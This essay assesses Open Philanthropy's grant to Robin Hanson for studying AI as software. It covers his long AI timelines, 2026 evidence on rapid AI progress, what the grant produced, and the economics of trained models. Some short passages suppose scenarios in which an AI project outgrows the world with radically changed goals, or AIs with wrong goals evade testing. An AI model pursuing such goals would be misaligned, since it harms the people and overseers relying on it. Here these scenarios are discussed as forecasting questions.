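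Hanson gives his own account of AI without foom in *An Outside View of AI Control*, another post in *Our Future*. He expected most advanced software to do narrow jobs, where the main dangers are doing the job badly and letting hostile people take control. Broader jobs such as management, investment and law would carry more risk, but he thought failures there would mostly hurt the organisations involved and their customers. This answers Christiano only if the failures stay separate. If many organisations relied on the same few models, they could all fail at once, even if no single AI had taken over.

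### A century or more

In September 2019, a few months after the grant's three-year budget period ended, Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. He had given much the same estimate in 2012. Bergal, one of the interviewers, thought these long timelines explained much of Hanson's disagreement with people working on AI risk (Bergal 2019).

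He connected timing to lumpiness. Suppose human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it depends on one breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance is about 0.5% each year, or nearly 10% over twenty years. If it depends on a hundred independent steps averaging two years each, the total will usually fall within about twenty years of the two-century mark, and an early surprise is very unlikely. (The hundred steps are an illustration, but they match Hanson's remark that smooth progress might take 10% more or less time than expected.)

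Smooth progress makes the arrival of human-level AI easier to predict, but a forecast still requires an estimate of the pace. Hanson preferred to ask experienced researchers how far their own specialities had come towards human-level ability in twenty years. If they say a tenth of the way, for example, the full distance would take two centuries at that pace. He distrusted researchers' forecasts of forty or fifty years for AI in general, partly because they gave much later dates when asked when most people would lose their jobs. He had also seen impressive demonstrations set off earlier booms, including in the 1960s and 1990s, that did not lead to human-level AI. But he accepted that past experience would stop being a good guide if the problems, tools or incentives changed.

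ChatGPT did not change his position much. In *AI Risk, Again*, from March 2023, also in *Our Future*, he expected the world economy to enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI. It would last about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He thought a decade was plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal AIs with the wrong goals. According to Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson said in an interview after ChatGPT's release that the chance of a world-ending fast takeoff was below 1%.

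That figure covers a whole chain of events, in which one obscure project outgrows the world before anyone can react and its goals change radically along the way. It does not rule out very rapid progress, or a disaster of Christiano's kind. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution lists "achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years" among the topics of its episode with him, alongside a centuries-long pause in innovation. The heading gives no odds, but it suggests that he was taking seriously a date earlier than his 2019 estimate. By autumn 2026, Hanson was writing mostly about culture and morality. Only one of his twelve posts between 18 September and 26 October had a title about AI, *Don't Other AIs*.

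### The evidence of late 2026

AI progress is now extremely fast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluator METR (2026) tracks the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. METR estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

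Training has sped up as well. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures on how well its base models predict unseen text from the company's own code. Their prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

Both results count heavily against Hanson's timelines, which assumed that progress would stay slow for a long time before AI could do nearly everything. They don't contradict his claim that change will be rapid after that. If METR's trend continued, models would be able to do tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, about a year's work, in under two years. Such extrapolations are risky, and METR's tasks are mostly in software. But for a century of work to remain, the trend would have to slow down enormously, or the remaining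 abilities would have to be far harder than everything AI has learned so far.

Evidence from office work points the same way, though there is less of it. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Jason Furman, who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of about 35 did. Hanson also relied on researchers' own sense of how far away advanced AI was, which has proved unstable. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts how the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would take another decade to work, then said two months later that he had never felt so far behind.

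The evidence on job automation, Hanson's preferred measure, supports him better. Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson sees "no sign of economy-wide job destruction", although he expects an effect on entry-level jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. This is fair reason to doubt that AI can already replace most workers, but poor evidence that it will take a century, because firms adopt technology slowly. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander expects AI to surpass the best human minds in most fields before firms have finished adopting AI that matches ordinary workers.

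The evidence on whether one system pulls away fits Hanson much better. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the main index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis on 28 October 2026. Three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were ahead of Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). Chinese companies are some months behind, but they have narrowed the gap partly by training on the outputs of American models, the kind of copying Hanson described in 2016.

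Even large advances have spread between developers. Tillman (2026) argues that progress in general AI sped up largely because developers adopted test-time scaling, in which a model uses more computation when answering, usually by reasoning at length. This one method improved performance in many areas at once, so progress was lumpier than Hanson expected. But OpenAI released its first such model in September 2024, and Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek had their own by January 2025.

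The gap between AI developers may be wider than public rankings show. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. At least two companies therefore have such models, but outsiders cannot compare them. And with only a handful of developers in the lead, progress is far from evenly spread across the world.

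Faster progress also makes it harder for competitors to keep up. Suppose a company is always three months behind the leader. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, the leader's models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the company's can. If the doubling time fell to one month, they could handle tasks eight times as long. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so a shorter doubling time is a real possibility. In 2022 Hanson argued against foom partly on the grounds that recent systems did "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement". That reason largely no longer holds, although people and models at several laboratories are now building the next models in parallel, rather than one system rewriting itself alone.

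## How far the grant met its aims

The grant could have met its aims even if Hanson is wrong about when AI will arrive. Open Philanthropy's questions for the later review were about the assistant, the book and whether the staff found the work useful. Only the question about the book has a clear public answer.

### The assistant

The budget attached to George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis* lists the assistant's job as a non-student post. Keller Scholl, Hanson's co-author on the automation study, is the most likely person to have filled it. An unsourced profile, me.sh's *Keller Scholl*, describes him as a former research assistant at the "Center for Public Choice", presumably the Center for Study of Public Choice at George Mason. A non-student post would also have suited Scholl because he would have been between a first degree at Oxford and a doctorate at Pardee RAND.

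However, the profile gives no dates and doesn't mention Hanson or the grant. Other economists at the centre could have employed Scholl. When Hanson announced their working paper in *Automation*, he called Scholl "my coauthor" and didn't mention an assistant. The grant could plausibly have paid Scholl, but nobody involved seems to have said so publicly. If it did, it helped produce the most careful empirical work on the grant's subject.

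### The book

The book on AI as software did not appear. Hanson's CV, which has citation counts from April 2022, lists *The Age of Em* and one later book, *The Elephant in the Brain*, written with Kevin Simler. The second came out in January 2018, midway through the grant, but it is about people's hidden motives and was finished before the project got going. When a reader of the grant announcement asked whether the new work would delay that book, the answer was that it was "already written" and "under review".

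According to the EA Forum's *Robin Hanson*, by April 2022 Hanson's next book project was about "grabby aliens", civilisations that expand through space and change what they reach. He does not appear to have explained what happened to the software book.

One likely reason is that Hanson had too little time. The budget covered a little over eleven months of his work in all. In the proposal, he said analyzing ems had been his main project "for the last few years", so Open Philanthropy was hoping for a similar book from much less paid time. He also had the earlier book to promote. A video of his TED talk on ems came out in August 2017, and a revised paperback followed in June 2018. The new book also depended on an economic description of software, which he had planned to develop in the first two years but never published.

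### What appeared, and when

The budgeted term ran from 25 May 2016 to 24 May 2019. The table lists the main works on or close to the grant's subject.

| Date | Work | Relation to the grant |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Interview with Open Philanthropy on sudden takeoff | Before the term |
| June 2016 | *The Age of Em* | Within the term, but written before it |
| Mid-2016 | *AI As Software Grant* | Names the grant |
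| December 2016 | *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* | Within the term |
| April 2017 | *Employment in the Age of Em* | Within the term |
| August 2017 | *Can Human-Like Software Win?* | Within the term |
| October 2017 | Reply to Yudkowsky on AlphaGo Zero | Within the term |
| March 2018 | Posts on lumpiness and citations | Within the term |
| February 2019 | *How Lumpy AI Services?* | Within the term |
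| April 2019 | *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* | Within the term |
| September 2019 | Interview with AI Impacts | After the term |
| December 2019 | Automation study with Scholl, working paper | After the term |
| August 2020 | Automation study, *Economics Letters* | After the term |

Only the announcement definitely names the grant. Hanson's CV has no grants section, and neither the abstract of the automation paper nor his two blog posts about it mention a funder. The table omits *A Tangled Task Future* because its date is uncertain.

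Dates alone are a poor guide to what the grant paid for. Hanson had blogged about AI for years without support, so he might have written the posts from 2017 to 2019 anyway. The grant is more likely to have supported the automation paper than its date suggests. Scholl and Hanson posted it more than six months after the budget ended, but in September 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that he had been working on the automation data "for the last few years", so much of that work must have fallen within the grant term.

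### Was the work useful?

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published an evaluation of the grant, so its answer to its third question is unknown. The only later payment listed on the grant page is the 2017 supplement for teaching costs.

The published verdicts are forecasts by readers of Hanson's announcement on Overcoming Bias. One thought the research had "a very low probability of really hitting the mark", because the future depends on too many factors, but expected it to improve the debate and offer better value than most social science grants. Another was amazed that anyone would call the payment charity. A computer science student advised Hanson to work with someone who knew current software practice, because one of his earlier posts had seemed at least a decade out of date.

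The automation study comes closest to the "useful data collection" that Open Philanthropy had hoped for. But as Hanson acknowledged to AI Impacts, it was of limited use to a funder worried about transformative AI. Most automation had nothing to do with AI research, the data did not separate the two, and tracking ordinary effects on jobs would reveal little about extreme possibilities. At best, people could use the data as a warning to start preparing.

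The paper received little attention. In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson complained that it had received "zero media attention" while reports of an imminent revolution continued as before. His CV lists three citations for the paper by April 2022, against 151 for *The Age of Em*. The book had four more years to collect citations, but three is still few for a paper on such a popular subject.

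Open Philanthropy also wanted the project to be a model for people analysing other scenarios. There is no documented case of anyone using it that way. Economists have since done related work. Jones and Tonetti, for example, use past automation to forecast the effects of AI, and others have scored the tasks in the O*NET database of occupations for exposure to AI. But this kind of work was already under way when Hanson and Scholl began, and they tested two earlier measures in their own paper. To serve as a model of scenario analysis, the project would have needed a worked example that started with assumptions about software and ended with a picture of society, which Hanson left out. His only full example is still *The Age of Em*, which he wrote without the grant.

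### Does modern AI resemble earlier software?

Open Philanthropy's main reservation in 2016 was that advanced AI might prove foreseeably different from other software.

Take a bank that wants to stop fraudulent transfers. A programmer might write a rule that holds any payment above $5,000 to a new account. If the rule annoys too many customers, the programmer finds the line and changes the figure. To train a model instead, engineers collect past transfers marked as honest or fraudulent and choose a network containing perhaps millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program then changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the model's errors:

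$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ measures the error on the examples, $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which that error rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the step size. After many steps the model may catch fraud that no programmer thought to describe, but no single line of code contains its rule about large payments. Engineers who dislike a decision usually have to train the model further or restrict it from outside, then test it again, since a change meant for one kind of payment can affect others.

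The bank still needs plenty of ordinary software, because the model only produces a score. Conventional programs fetch the account records, hold the payment, log the decision and let an employee reverse it. Similarly, in products built on language models, code written by a person or an AI controls what the model can see and do.

Some of Hanson's readers raised the difference as soon as he announced the grant. One pointed out that developers train neural networks on huge datasets instead of specifying their behaviour, and expected software to become steadily harder to reason about. Another made the point in economic terms, as Hanson had asked. Suppose accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of training examples, while the cost of preparing them rises in proportion to their number. If ten times the data adds ten percentage points, and 70% accuracy costs $1 million, then 80% costs $10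 million and 90% costs $100 million (these figures are only illustrative). When every task needs its own data, few tasks justify the cost of going from 80% to 90%. But if one model can handle a thousand tasks, the $100 million comes to $100,000 per task.

Language models are much closer to the second case, which is the biggest departure from the world Hanson set out to study. He imagined a growing stock of separate tools, but developers now put a large part of the cost into one general model.

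The jobs at risk may be different too. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 O*NET tasks using Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. He considered how much performance on a task varies, how far it depends on know-how that is hard to put into words, how much data exists and what current algorithms lack. Management, science and engineering were the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction the least. In Scholl and Hanson's data, by contrast, mathematics and creative thinking were associated with less automation. The studies partly agree, since both link higher pay to more automation or exposure. Schaal's index also predicts where AI could be used and does not measure where firms have used it.

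There is also a good case that AI continues earlier trends in software and automation. Software has always been expensive to develop and cheap to copy, and trained models fit that pattern, although running a large one costs more than running most programs. Firms also have to connect a model to old systems before it is much use, which is the difficulty Hanson emphasised in his work on tangled tasks. Jones and Tonetti see enough continuity to use past automation as their guide to AI. They estimate that the productivity of capital has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than the productivity of labour and general efficiency gains combined. Over twenty years, a gap of that size makes machines more than two and a half times as productive relative to everything else. In their account, AI would shift more kinds of work to those faster-improving machines.

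Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* calls AI "software" in defining transformative AI, but that definition deliberately assumes no particular design, so it does not settle the matter. Hanson's scenario assumed more, because he needed costs and values to follow familiar patterns. Still, his proposal required only that AI's costs and productivity be "typical of some already observed types of software", so he could have used trained neural networks, which already existed in 2015, as his baseline.

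On balance, the reservation was justified for the models themselves, but much less so for putting them to use. It is harder to say whether this difference was foreseeable. Readers could see in 2016 that training might change the economics, but another reader of the same post thought deep learning would do well only in narrow fields and leave people in charge of the overall decisions. Hanson had promised to extend his framework to cover the most common objections, and this was one of them. The failure to publish that framework hurt the project more than the choice of scenario did.

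### What the money could buy

The grant cost about $92,000 a year. Any other research Hanson put off to do the project also counts against the grant, and his later work on aliens suggests that such research could have been worthwhile. However, the project was only part-time, and according to his CV, he also published on prediction markets and the long-term future during the same period.

The less likely a scenario is, the more a study of it must be worth if the scenario comes true to justify the same grant. If Hanson's scenario had a 10% chance of coming true and his study had no benefit otherwise, the study would have had to be worth about $2.8 million in that scenario to justify its grant. At a 1% chance, it would have had to be worth about $28 million. Hanson told AI Impacts that researchers should divide their effort among scenarios roughly by probability, with some extra for those with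 extreme consequences. He added that nobody knows how extreme a scenario is until someone has explored it, which is a fair argument for a modest first look at many scenarios.

Open Philanthropy was also paying a critic of its priorities. In the 2019 interview, Hanson said it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, and compared building a research field for it to asking people in the year 1000 to study nuclear war. He thought a hundred researchers were probably enough and that ten might be. He also feared that decades of early warnings would leave the public unwilling to believe a timely one. If he had been right, listening to him could have saved a funder far more than the grant's $277,435. His advice to wait depended heavily on AI being a long way off, and AI progress in 2026 has badly weakened that advice.

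Hanson's criticism could be useful even if it was wrong, provided that people answered it. One reader of the announcement predicted that his opponents would "have to sharpen their arguments" once he had carefully described his assumptions. Several of them did argue with him about sudden takeoff, but in 2019 he said that he got "very little engagement". He had given them little to engage with on the economics of software. He had also been a public dissenter since at least 2008, so the grant should be credited only with what it added.

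Open Philanthropy made two other grants of similar size, which show what else that amount could fund. In December 2016 it gave $199,000 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, for preliminary work led by Peter Eckersley. According to Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016), the work was meant to address questions relevant to policy, and Eckersley was a good candidate because of his experience in policy and advocacy. This work was closer than Hanson's project to what Karnofsky had said he wanted.

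In August 2023 Open Philanthropy divided $225,000 among six winning entries in its AI Worldviews Contest. It was paying for finished arguments, and wanted new considerations that could change its views on AI timelines and risk. Hanson had written a paper in 1998 on why grants had won out over prizes in science. If Open Philanthropy had offered him a prize instead of a grant, it would have paid nothing for a book that never appeared, but he might never have spent several years on the automation data.
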